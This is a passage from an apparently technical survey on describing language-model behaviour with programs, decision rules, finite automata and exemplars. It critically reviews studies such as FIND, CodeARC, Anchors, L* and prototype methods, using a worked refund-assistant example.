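On the string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.23 for its code and 0.82 for its prose. The two tests are too different for these scores to show that prose is much better for describing operations on text. An evaluator that guesses will choose correctly one time in three, while guessed code will almost never produce the exact string. Llama-2-70b scored 0.01 for code and 0.33 for prose, so the evaluator did no better with its prose than by guessing. If the prose scale starts at the guessing rate instead of at zero, GPT-4's 0.82 becomes (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.73.

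The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from how much detail each test requires. One FIND function reverses a word and changes each "a" to "b", so "apple" becomes "elppb". If an agent notices only the reversal, the description "It reverses the word" still lets the evaluator choose apple → elppb over apple → APPLE, but the equivalent code returns "elppa" and fails. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that the matching test is more forgiving of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. A fairer comparison would use the same test for both, for example by having a reader write out the exact string that the prose predicts.

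Even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and one common failure was to miss small regions where a function behaved differently. In the numeric functions, the shortest corrupted stretches were 5 units long in a range of 256. Testing every fifth number would have found all of them with about 52 inputs, and the agent could send many inputs at once. But GPT-4 averaged only about four rounds of queries per function, so a better search might have found the missed regions without a change of description language.

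FIND's accuracy tests also barely penalise this kind of omission. For example, suppose a function returns the absolute value of its input, except for inputs between −5 and 5, where it returns 64, the average absolute value over the whole range. A program that computes the plain absolute value is badly wrong between −5 and 5, but its normalised error is only about 0.03, well below the limit of 0.1. The prose test is only slightly stricter. For a relation with an exception, two of the ten questions are about the exception, so a description that omits it can still score 0.8. Schwettmann and colleagues also asked agents to state any unusual region separately, which is a better way to find out whether they noticed it.

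GPT-4 did much better on the entity functions when it was given useful words to start with. Agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids, and GPT-4 scored 0.56. When it began with ten supplied words, two of them related to the right topic, it scored 0.89. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model rarely has such a list, because writing one requires a good guess about the answer.

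### Later models on similar tasks

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models could recover 1,114 hidden Python functions, each 2 to 74 lines long. A model started with ten examples and could see up to 30 in all. It could also submit a program to a tool that looked for inputs on which the program and the hidden function differed. If the tool found one, the model received it and had one more attempt. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 52.7% of the functions.

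Fitting the ten starting examples was weak evidence that a program was correct. Of o3-mini's first programs, 67.6% fitted all ten examples, but only 38.9% survived the search for counterexamples, so more than four in ten of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. In one case, a model's program and the hidden function gave the same answers until the tool tested a type of list element that made the hidden function crash.

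Adding more examples doesn't necessarily help. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, while a Bayesian method kept improving. GPT-4o did improve when it could choose further inputs itself. It gained less when it received the same inputs and outputs as ready-made examples, so part of the benefit came from testing its own hypotheses. Human experts examined 20 of its failures on programs and found that in 17 the hypothesis was more complicated than the evidence called for. Another language model had scored these hypotheses as prose, so the experiment measured how well GPT-4o understood the programs, not whether it could have written them.

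*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, by Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of black boxes, including circuits, ciphers and game opponents. OpenAI's o3 scored above 70% on most easy ones and about 40% on most hard ones. Yin and colleagues blame poor planning, since the models didn't adapt their queries well to what they had learned. The researchers mainly scored the models' answers on new inputs, so a model could do well without stating the rule.

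More recent models do far better on games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, and 58.7% with ordinary coding tools. A score of 100% means playing as efficiently as people who are new to the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 21 public games of DiG-bench with Schema, and 19 without it. In DiG-bench, the player has to discover rules about short strings of symbols.

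Zeng and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between code and prose than FIND's. On the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% when it recorded its theory of the game as a program and 58.8% when it used prose. Much of the difference may arise because a computer can replay past moves through a program and search it for a plan. When the researchers kept the program but removed one of these uses at a time, the score fell to between 52.4% and 62.3%. The score measures how well the agent plays, though, so it is only indirect evidence about fidelity.

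These games are software, so each has exact rules that a programmer wrote. Success on them shows that current models can find a manageable program when one exists, but there may be no such program for a chatbot's behaviour.

### Programs for a real language model

In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford student project, Tey and Jiang tried describing a real language model's behaviour in code after practising on known programs. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each program they wrote by the share of cases it matched. The test set was 11 programs, including a rock-paper-scissors referee and the counting game FizzBuzz. The average pass rate was 0.91 when the model received a set of examples and 0.61 when it had to choose its own inputs over up to five turns.

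Tey and Jiang treat the gap as a measure of how hard it is to choose good inputs, but the two experiments also used different models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion, and trained them differently. The model that scored 0.61 had trained on 96 programs and was tested on 11 others. The model that scored 0.91 appears to have trained on those 11 test programs, and its average uses the best score it reached on each during training. So the 0.91 probably reflects a long search for each program rather than a success rate on new ones. Before training, the best average with given examples was 0.64, and the average with self-chosen inputs was 0.28.

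Both models had trouble with a program that converts marks into grades, scoring 0.52 and 0.45. They tended to find the right chain of conditions but get the boundaries wrong, such as 90 instead of 93 for the top grade. A systematic search would solve this. An agent can locate a boundary between 0 and 100 to the nearest mark with seven queries by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

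Tey and Jiang then looked for programs that match Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, Gemini had to recommend whether to buy a house, given its price, floor area and distance from a school. The resulting program was only a few lines long. It returns "yes" if the price is below 150,000, the floor area is above 1,000 square feet and the distance is above 0.2 (Tey and Jiang don't give the unit), and "no" otherwise.

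The program matched 87% of Gemini's answers on houses that the search hadn't used. Whether this is impressive depends on how often Gemini answered "no", which Tey and Jiang don't report. If Gemini rejected 60% of the houses, a program that always returns "no" would score 60%, far below 87%. If Gemini rejected 90%, it would score 90%, slightly above 87%. It is quite possible that Gemini rejected a large majority, since the program recommends only houses that meet three conditions at once.

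The third condition is also odd, because it implies that Gemini rejects houses for being too close to the school. This could be a real quirk or an accident of the sample. The claim is specific, so it is easy to check by giving Gemini pairs of house descriptions that differ only in distance from the school.

In the other task, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers. The program the search found always picks the second number, and it matched 72% of the answers. This program is itself a constant answer, since it ignores the numbers. Picking at random would match 50%, so Gemini leaned towards the second position.

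The program doesn't explain the other 28% of answers. Gemini's answer to the same pair might vary from one run to the next or always be the same, as in Anna's and Ben's readings of "70% of claims". A tester could find out by sending each pair several times in both orders.

### Weighing many programs

Instead of choosing one program, an observer can keep several and let the evidence decide how much each should count. Jha and colleagues do this with ROTE, a method that watches an agent and predicts its next action. A language model first writes many candidate programs. ROTE then weighs them by Bayes' rule:

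weight of a program ∝ prior × product of P(action | program) over all observed actions

Each program predicts a single action, so one wrong prediction would normally rule it out. To prevent this, ROTE gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions. It then combines the predictions of the highest-weighted programs in proportion to their weights.

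For example, program A approves refund claims up to £100 and program B approves them up to £60. If ε is 0.1 and the assistant has three possible actions, each program gives the action it predicts a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. Among the five exemplars without a legal threat, A gets one wrong, the refused £65 jacket. B gets two wrong, the approved £65 jacket and the £90 lamp. With equal priors, A is therefore 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as probable as B, so its weight is about 0.95. The weighted average of the two programs' predictions gives an £80 claim a 0.86 probability of approval.

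The true probability is 0.7, and more evidence of the same kind would make the prediction worse, because A's weight would approach 1 and the predicted probability would approach 0.9. Both programs apply a fixed rule with occasional errors, at the same rate for every input, so neither can represent a decision that is random only in the middle band.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on agents that each followed one of ten scripts in a simple grid world, on people playing in the same world, and on language models doing chores in simulated homes. ROTE predicted their actions more accurately than three other methods, by as much as 50%. In the grid world, its overall accuracy was close to that of human predictors, though they were better at predicting some behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

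The household agents are the most relevant case for describing an AI model, because language models controlled them. The test was modest, since ROTE had to predict only one high-level action per episode from a list of 19. Requiring the programs to be finite-state machines made the predictions significantly worse.

Once ROTE has its programs, it can make further predictions quickly, and some of the programs still work when the same agent moves to a new environment. But a weighted collection of programs is harder to read than a single program. A shop manager who wants to know what the refund assistant will do would have to read several programs and keep track of how much to trust each.

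### Different programs with the same outputs

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how often several programs fit the same behaviour, using wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

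Behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis starts with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. Given someone's wrong answer, a language model proposes changes to a few lines of the program that might make it produce that answer. The method runs each changed program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells on larger grids.

The method reproduced 49.1% of 7,402 wrong answers from people. It reproduced between 51.5% and 62.8% of the wrong answers from two language models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort. This is a good result given how many programs are possible. On the puzzles where LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible single-line change, more than 16 million changes reproduced only 25.8% of the human errors. They had excluded blank answers, copied grids and apparent mouse slips, so the percentages apply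 to the errors most likely to follow from a rule.

The method found a median of two different programs per human error it reproduced, and four or more for at least a quarter of those errors. A longer search would probably have found more, since the method made only 15 attempts per error. However, each program had to match only one output. A program that has to match hundreds of outputs will have fewer alternatives, although CodeARC shows that ten examples are often too few.

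LeGris and colleagues also created 148 errors by altering programs themselves, so they knew which program had produced each error. With up to three changes allowed, the method found a program that reproduced the error in all but one case, but it found the program that had produced the error in only 62–65% of cases. In one example, the correct rule turns single cells into 3 × 3 squares of a new colour, and the error leaves the middle cell unchanged. A program could produce this error by recolouring only the background around the cell, or by drawing the outline of the square without filling it in.

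If two such programs give the same output on every grid, either will do as a description of the behaviour. The difference matters only to someone who wants to know how the solver arrived at the answer, and LeGris and colleagues say their programs don't show how a person found a rule. Programs that agree on the known cases but disagree on new ones are a bigger problem. About 1.7% of the reproduced human errors came with a program that also fitted every demonstration in the puzzle, so nothing in the demonstrations ruled it out. For the language model Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 6.7% on a smaller set of puzzles.

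The obvious remedy is to test inputs on which the remaining programs disagree. A tester can separate A from B with an £80 claim, but not with a £30 claim, which both programs approve. Chan and Cotterell automate this choice by selecting, at each step, the input whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the programs. If the right program starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and every answer eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, nine queries will reach it, as long as no wrong program started with more weight.

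Language models give too much weight to their first guesses. In Chan and Cotterell's experiments on CodeARC, the program a model weighted most heavily at the start was right far less often than its weight implied, so the search often stopped at a wrong program. The method still improved results for five of the six small models they tried. With ten starting examples, Olmo3-7B's success rate rose from 11% to 33%, while Ministral-8B's fell from 26% to 23%.

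Choosing inputs by disagreement also can't reveal a behaviour that is missing from every candidate. If none of the candidate programs for the refund assistant has a rule for legal threats, they will treat a £30 claim from a customer's solicitor like any other £30 claim. The programs all agree on that message, so the method would never select it.

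## Descriptions as rules and automata

Rules and finite automata can express much less than Python, but a computer can always either prove that two such descriptions agree on every input or find an input on which they differ, which isn't possible for programs in general. This helps someone who has described last month's chatbot and this month's and wants to know where the descriptions differ. The comparison covers only the descriptions, so the author still has to test each one against the model it describes.

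### Lists, sets and trees

A rule tests features of the input, such as the amount of a refund claim, and gives an output. In a decision list, such as the four rules for the refund assistant, the reader works from the top and stops at the first rule that applies. In a decision set, the rules have no order, so each one has to be right on its own. The author also specifies a default output for inputs that no rule covers and a way to break ties between conflicting rules. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an output.

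The refund rules show how a proof of equivalence works. They use only two features, whether the message mentions legal action and which of three price bands the claim falls in, so there are six kinds of message to check. The check shows that rule 2, which approves claims of up to £50, is redundant, because without it rule 4 would approve the same claims. The list is therefore equivalent to this decision set:

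- If the message mentions legal action, pass it to a human.
- If it doesn't, and the claim is £100 or less, approve it.
- If it doesn't, and the claim is above £100, decline it.

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) points out that lists, sets and trees have the same expressive power. None of them can use a feature that nobody listed. Suppose that another shop's assistant approves middle-band claims if the customer attaches a photo and refuses them otherwise, and that 70% of customers attach one. No set of rules about amounts and legal action can state this, however long it is. The most accurate rules of that kind would approve every middle-band claim and be wrong on 30% of them.

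The three forms can state the same things, but people may not read them equally well. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that lists are harder to understand because each "else" hides conditions. In one of their medical examples, the third rule in a list predicts diabetes for patients over a certain age and weight, but it applies only to patients who did not match the earlier rules for lung cancer and depression. *No silver bullet* sets a test that exposes this problem, which is whether a person can find, by hand, a correct reason for any prediction, with no unnecessary conditions. Someone who looks up a £30 claim in the refund list might give "it was £50 or less" as the reason for approval, but that reason is incorrect because a legal threat would have changed the outcome.

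Lakkaraju and colleagues tested their argument on 47 students from a data mining course. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing diseases. The students described in words which patients would get a particular diagnosis and answered true-or-false questions.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct written descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
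| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The difference in written descriptions is very large, but order may not explain all of it. Different algorithms produced the set and the list, so their rules also differed in content. The task also favoured sets, because describing everyone with a diagnosis means collecting the hidden conditions from the whole list. The study didn't test predicting the output for one patient, which only requires going down the list until a rule applies. Sets also have a hidden part, the default or the tie-breaker, which decided between 14% and 22% of cases in the three datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues used.

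### Anchors

A set of rules that covers every input may be too long to read or too inaccurate to trust. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, instead look for single rules that cover only some inputs but are nearly always right about them. An anchor starts from one input x and the model's output f(x). Its quality depends on two numbers:

precision = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that the rule applies to z

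coverage = probability that the rule applies to z

where z is a random variation of x. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision is at least 95%, and among anchors, the one with the highest coverage is best.

For example, a film-review classifier labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor for this prediction was the presence of the words "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues tested this rule by replacing the other words with random words of the same part of speech, and the output almost always stayed positive.

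The search for an anchor needs only black-box access. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it sends variations to the model until it can identify the ten most precise candidate rules with fair confidence, and keeps those. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that pass the threshold.

This preference for coverage can remove rare exceptions. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 messages to the refund assistant are claims of up to £50, including the only two that mention legal action, and that the variations have the same proportions. The rule "if the claim is £50 or less, it approves" then has a precision of 598/600, or 99.7%. Adding "and the message doesn't mention legal action" would raise the precision to 100% but lower the coverage from 60% to 59.8%, so the search would select the rule without the exception.

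The assistant's middle band has no anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a rule matching only x is always an anchor, though a useless one. But this assumes that the model is deterministic, and the assistant would approve a repeated £65 claim only 70% of the time, well below the threshold.

Anchors usually cover few inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tried them on nine classifiers that predicted incomes, reoffending or bad loans. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and average coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%. Choosing several anchors that complement each other improves coverage. For one reoffending model, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, but ten well-chosen ones covered about half. Inputs near a decision boundary need very specific rules, and one income prediction had an anchor with nine conditions. Two anchors can also give different predictions for the same input.

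In a study with 26 students, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. The students predicted a model's outputs and could answer "I don't know". For the income model, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43% of cases and were right every time. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89% of cases but were right in only 68% of those. They seem to have applied the explanation to cases it didn't fit.

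The results were less clear in other comparisons. For the reoffending model, students were right about 98% of the time with either method, but those with LIME made more than twice as many predictions. After students saw a second explanation of the income model, their precision was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. Students answered faster with anchors in every comparison.

### Automata and the L* algorithm

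Rules over fixed features are awkward for behaviour that depends on the order of events in a conversation. A finite automaton handles this better. It has a fixed number of states, each new message determines its next state, and its current state determines the output. For example, if a shop's chat system permanently passes a conversation to a human at the customer's second complaint, an automaton needs three states to describe it: no complaints, one complaint, and two or more.

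A finite automaton can't count without limit. Suppose the system instead involved a human whenever the customer's complaints so far outnumbered their thanks. A customer who is three thanks ahead needs four complaints to reach a human, one who is four ahead needs five, and so on. Each lead requires its own state, and the lead has no limit. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) uses to introduce the subject. Under the theorem, two histories belong to the same group if every continuation has the same result after both, and a finite automaton can describe the behaviour only if the number of groups is finite. If conversations had a maximum length, an automaton would exist, but it could be far too large to read.

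Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) finds these groups through queries. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) describes it as a game between a learner and a teacher who answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner asks for the output on one sequence. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample.

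Suppose a tester uses L* on the chat system with the two-complaint limit. The tester sorts messages into complaints (c) and other messages (o), and records 1 if a human has taken over by the end of a sequence and 0 if not.

1. The tester tries the empty conversation, c and o. All three give 0, so the simplest automaton has a single state and never involves a human.
2. The tester proposes this automaton, and the teacher rejects it with the counterexample cc, which gives 1.
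3. The tester adds c and cc to the table, along with every way of extending them by one message. So far, the empty conversation and c look alike, since both give 0. But one more complaint gives 0 after the empty conversation and 1 after c, so they can't be the same state. The tester adds a column for "one more complaint" to tell them apart.

The table now looks like this:

| Conversation so far | Output now | Output after one more complaint |
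|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| cc | 1 | 1 |
| o | 0 | 0 |
| co | 0 | 1 |
| cco | 1 | 1 |
| ccc | 1 | 1 |

The top three rows are all different, so they become the three states. The other rows show which state each message leads to. For example, the row for co matches the row for c, so an ordinary message after one complaint leaves the automaton in the same state. Every lower row matches one of the top three, so no state is missing. The tester proposes the three-state automaton and the teacher confirms it, after two equivalence queries and membership queries on 11 different conversations.

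### A model can't confirm a description

A black-box chat model can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. The tester can see what the model does with a given conversation, but can't query it to find out whether an automaton describes its behaviour correctly. The usual substitute for an equivalence query is to try random conversations and look for one where the automaton's prediction differs from the model's behaviour.

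Testing on random conversations can fail at the first step. If only 1% of conversations contain a second complaint, the one-state automaton has a 37% chance of matching the system on all 100 random conversations. The tester would then conclude that the system never involves a human. L*'s exact guarantee therefore becomes a statistical one, like the guarantee for programs.

Even full access to a model wouldn't make it feasible, in general, to check whether an automaton is equivalent to it. *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) cites a proof about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. The proof shows that deciding whether such a network is equivalent to a weighted automaton, which has numbers attached to its transitions, is at best intractable and may be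 impossible.

### Automata for language models

A language model also gives probabilities, whereas L* requires yes-or-no answers. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts the algorithm to learn automata in which each state has a probability for every possible next token. In this version, a membership query returns the probability of the last token in a sequence. An observer with only black-box access would have to estimate that probability by repeated sampling.

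A recurrent network can produce an unlimited number of slightly different distributions, so an exact comparison might never find two histories in the same state. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two distributions as equal if no probability differs by more than a tolerance t. But if t is 0.1, 0.60 matches 0.68 and 0.68 matches 0.76, while 0.60 doesn't match 0.76. So the algorithm has to sort histories into groups in which every pair matches, then split any group from which the same token would lead to two different groups.

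The tolerance can determine what the description contains. For one network, a tolerance of 0.1 produced an automaton with a single state, which passed the sampling test even though its most likely next token differed from the network's 38% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and looser limits on which rare sequences to include, the automaton had 152 states and differed 9% of the time.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two-layer recurrent networks with 20 to 100 units per hidden layer. When a small automaton had generated the training data, the method recovered its structure exactly. It did this for all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple patterns of 0s and 1s, and for three languages that require memory of the distant past.

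The method did much worse on natural data. One network had learned to spell English verbs from a dataset that *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) also used. The learned automaton had 4,999 states, close to the limit of 5,000, and its top prediction still differed from the network's 30% of the time. A table that predicts each letter from the previous few differed only 10% of the time, but it had 186,601 entries, and both descriptions are too large for a person to read.

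Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024), in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, removed the tolerance and restored the exactness of the original algorithm. Their version puts two histories in the same state if the weights of all their continuations match up to a constant factor. It returns the smallest correct automaton in time that grows no faster than N⁵M²k², where N is the number of states in that automaton, M is the length of the longest counterexample and k is the number of symbols. This holds only if the behaviour has a finite automaton of the right kind and the teacher can answer equivalence queries. They present a theorem without experiments on networks and acknowledge that finite automata can't represent every language model efficiently.

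Other work on extraction has used similarly small networks or very simple languages. Ayache and colleagues used queries alone to extract automata from networks trained on 48 synthetic datasets and two real ones. Lacroce and colleagues can find a nearly optimal automaton of a chosen size, but only for sequences made from a single repeated symbol. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that handles very large alphabets, but compares it with earlier methods on networks trained on Tomita grammars.

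### An automaton for a current agent

For a large language model, the first difficulty is choosing the automaton's alphabet. The tester of the chat system had two symbols, but real messages and actions rarely repeat exactly. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) leave this step to a language model. They recorded an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash as it looked for security weaknesses in 12 test computers, with 20 runs on each. A language model then proposed categories for the agent's actions and the computer's responses, merged categories with similar meanings, and labelled every step.

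Alergia, a state-merging algorithm, turned the labelled runs into a Markov chain, an automaton whose transitions have probabilities. It arranges the runs in a tree and merges points after which the runs continue in similar ways. It works only from recordings, without testing the agent in new situations.

The chains show patterns that are hard to see in a single run. On one computer, after the agent found the weakness it needed, it used that weakness immediately 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. But there were only 20 runs. If each reached that point once, 30% means 6 runs, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 50%.

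The states may also be unreliable. In the comparison by Weiss and colleagues, Alergia used 500,000 samples to learn an automaton that predicted a nine-state language almost perfectly but had 56 states. In ATLAS, the states depend on how the language model labelled the steps. A computer can prove properties of the resulting chain, but not that a step labelled "useful discovery" deserved that label. The same limitation applies to any rule with a condition such as "mentions legal action".

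Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains were useful by passing knowledge from them to a smaller model, Ministral 8B. The smaller model succeeded in 3 of 60 runs without help and in 17 of 60 with the best of four transfer methods. The other three methods gave between 1 and 5 successes. This suggests that the chains contain useful information about the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well they predict the original agent. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also mention two other projects that fit Markov chains to language-model agents. ProbGuard uses the chains to monitor agents, and Trace2Chain uses them to measure agents' reliability.

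### How people read rules and logic

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured what makes a decision set hard to use. They recruited 900 people online and gave them rules about the meals or medicines that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. More than half failed the practice questions or took too long, which left 367. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules.

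Lage and colleagues timed people answering questions about rule sets of up to ten lines. Each extra line added about a second to the time for a correct answer, though the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. Each new concept, such as a defined group of symptoms, added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rule spelled out a concept in full than when the concept was named and defined separately. The researchers had expected the opposite. Defining terms to shorten a set of rules may therefore make it slower to read.

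None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower instead. Sets with hundreds of rules could give a different result. People did make more mistakes when asked whether a recommendation would still be right or wrong after a change to one symptom than when asked to work out a recommendation. Asking whether the refund assistant would have approved the same claim without the legal threat is the harder kind of question.

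People do much worse when they have to work out everything that a formal description allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold or must eventually happen. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formula that restricted one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

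The average score was 45%. Half of the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid", and when a formula allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

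This task was harder than predicting a single output because it required searching through all the plans that a formula allowed. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to the scores, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Computers are better suited to searching through plans, so the low scores are a reason to have a computer check a formal description before people rely on it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, but none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

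## Descriptions by example and prototype

An exemplar only records an output the model gave, so it can't turn out to be false, as a rule about the model can. But it covers a single message, so to predict the reply to a new one, readers have to decide which exemplars the new message resembles, and two careful readers can decide differently.

### Two readers of the same six exemplars

Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, compare how the two fields model this kind of judgement. Models in both fields need a set of features for representing cases, a reference set of cases with known outputs, and a measure of how similar two cases are. The simplest model gives a new case the output of the most similar known case. In what psychologists call an exemplar theory, every remembered case counts in proportion to its similarity. In the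 notation used earlier, the prediction is then

D(y|x) = (total similarity of x to exemplars with output y) / (total similarity of x to all exemplars)

An author who lists exemplars supplies only the reference set. D is undefined for a new input until a reader adds the features and the similarity measure.

Suppose Carla and David read the six refund exemplars. Both conclude that legal threats go to a human. For any other message, Carla looks for the exemplar with the closest price, while David looks for the one with the most similar problem.

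| New message | Carla predicts | David predicts | The assistant's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lining of my £25 hat is torn." | Approve, like the £20 mug | Decline, like the torn coat | Approve |
| "My £130 parcel never came." | Decline, like the £140 coat | Approve, like the missing lamp | Decline |
| "My £110 vase arrived cracked." | Approve, like the £90 lamp | Approve, like the cracked mug | Decline |

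On these three messages, the same exemplars have a fidelity of 0.67 when Carla reads them and 0 when David does. Yet David's method fits the six exemplars as well as Carla's, and he would be right about an assistant that refunds missing and broken items but not torn ones. Both readers made the same wrong prediction about the vase, so agreement between readers doesn't guarantee that they are right.

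### Typical cases and boundary cases

Authors can't control how people read exemplars, but they can choose which ones to show. Zubek and Kuncheva describe two early selection methods from machine learning with opposite aims.

Wilson's editing method (1972) keeps typical cases by deleting any case whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different output. This removes errors from noisy data, but it also removes real randomness. In the refund assistant's middle band, where it approves 70% of claims, a refused claim will usually have mostly approved neighbours. With three neighbours per claim, the method would delete about 78% of the refusals and 22% of the approvals. The approval rate among the remaining claims would be about 89%.

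Hart's condensing method (1968) tends to keep boundary cases. It starts with one case and adds any case that the current selection gets wrong, until the selection reproduces the whole dataset. Suppose a simpler assistant approves everything up to £100 and declines the rest, and its log has claims for £20, £50, £95, £105 and £150. Starting from £20, the method adds £105, which the selection had wrongly classed as approved. It then adds £95, which had been wrongly classed as declined because it is closer to £105 than to £20. Those three claims are enough to reproduce the log, and a reader who compares prices will place the limit at £100. The method would store many claims from the random middle band, though, because approvals and refusals are mixed there.

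A prototype is a single example, chosen or constructed to represent a whole group, so it doesn't show how much the group varies. Zubek and Kuncheva give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. The sphere is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary more in size, but nobody could work that out from one typical basketball and one typical watermelon.

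### Prototypes and criticisms

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes are rarely sufficient on their own. Their method, MMD-critic, also selects "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides about the paper, sets out the objective. For a dataset of n cases and a similarity measure k, the method looks for the set of prototypes S that maximises

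J(S) = 2 × (average similarity between cases in the dataset and prototypes) − (average similarity between prototypes)

The first term rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the second penalises prototypes that resemble each other. The method builds S one case at a time, adding the case that raises J the most. Under certain conditions, the resulting J is guaranteed to be at least 63% of the best possible value.

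To find criticisms, the method gives each case x a score:

f(x) = (average similarity of x to the dataset) − (average similarity of x to the prototypes)

A large positive score means that the prototypes underrepresent cases like x, and a large negative score means that they overrepresent them. The method selects cases with large positive or negative scores as criticisms, and favours criticisms that differ from each other.

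Suppose an author applies this to 1,000 messages to the refund assistant: 598 small claims, 150 middle-band claims, 250 large claims and 2 legal threats. The author sets the similarity of two messages to 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The first three prototypes are then two small claims and one large one. Middle-band claims score 0.15, since they make up 15% of the messages and none of the prototypes, so the first criticism is a middle-band claim, which is a useful addition. But legal threats score only 0.002 and would come last. A case that resembles nothing else always gets a low score, so the method finds common kinds of case that the prototypes miss, but is poor at finding rare exceptions.

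The result also depends on k and on how the author measures similarity. If the author had measured it by product type, the method might have selected a jacket, a lamp and a mug. Readers interpret the exemplars using their own sense of similarity, so a selection that is representative by the author's measure may mislead readers who use a different one.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study with four people, who sorted new animal pictures into six groups. Accuracy was 87.5% with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with the same number of images, all prototypes, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all of the images. Choosing the images seems to have helped, whereas showing all of them worked about as well as showing a random few. With four participants, though, the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be chance. The participants were also learning what the groups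 of pictures had in common, not predicting a model's mistakes.

### How well people predict from examples

In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict the decisions of an actual model, a classifier that looks for propaganda in news sentences. The classifier compares each sentence with 20 learned prototypes and bases its decision entirely on those comparisons. For each test sentence, people saw either the five training sentences that best represented the most influential prototypes or five random ones. They then predicted the model's decision on a five-point scale whose middle option was "I have no idea".

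| | Prototype examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 50% | 43.3% |
| Unable to predict | 8% | 23.3% |

Das and colleagues compare these results with 40% for random guessing, since two of the five options counted as correct. But the prototypes' advantage may come only from people being more willing to answer when shown them. Among people who made a prediction, about 54% were right with prototypes and 56% with random examples, while a coin toss would get 50%. This is a poor result for examples, especially since the conditions were favourable. The model had picked the most relevant prototypes for each sentence, so readers didn't need their own similarity measure to find them. Someone with black-box access couldn't select them this way.

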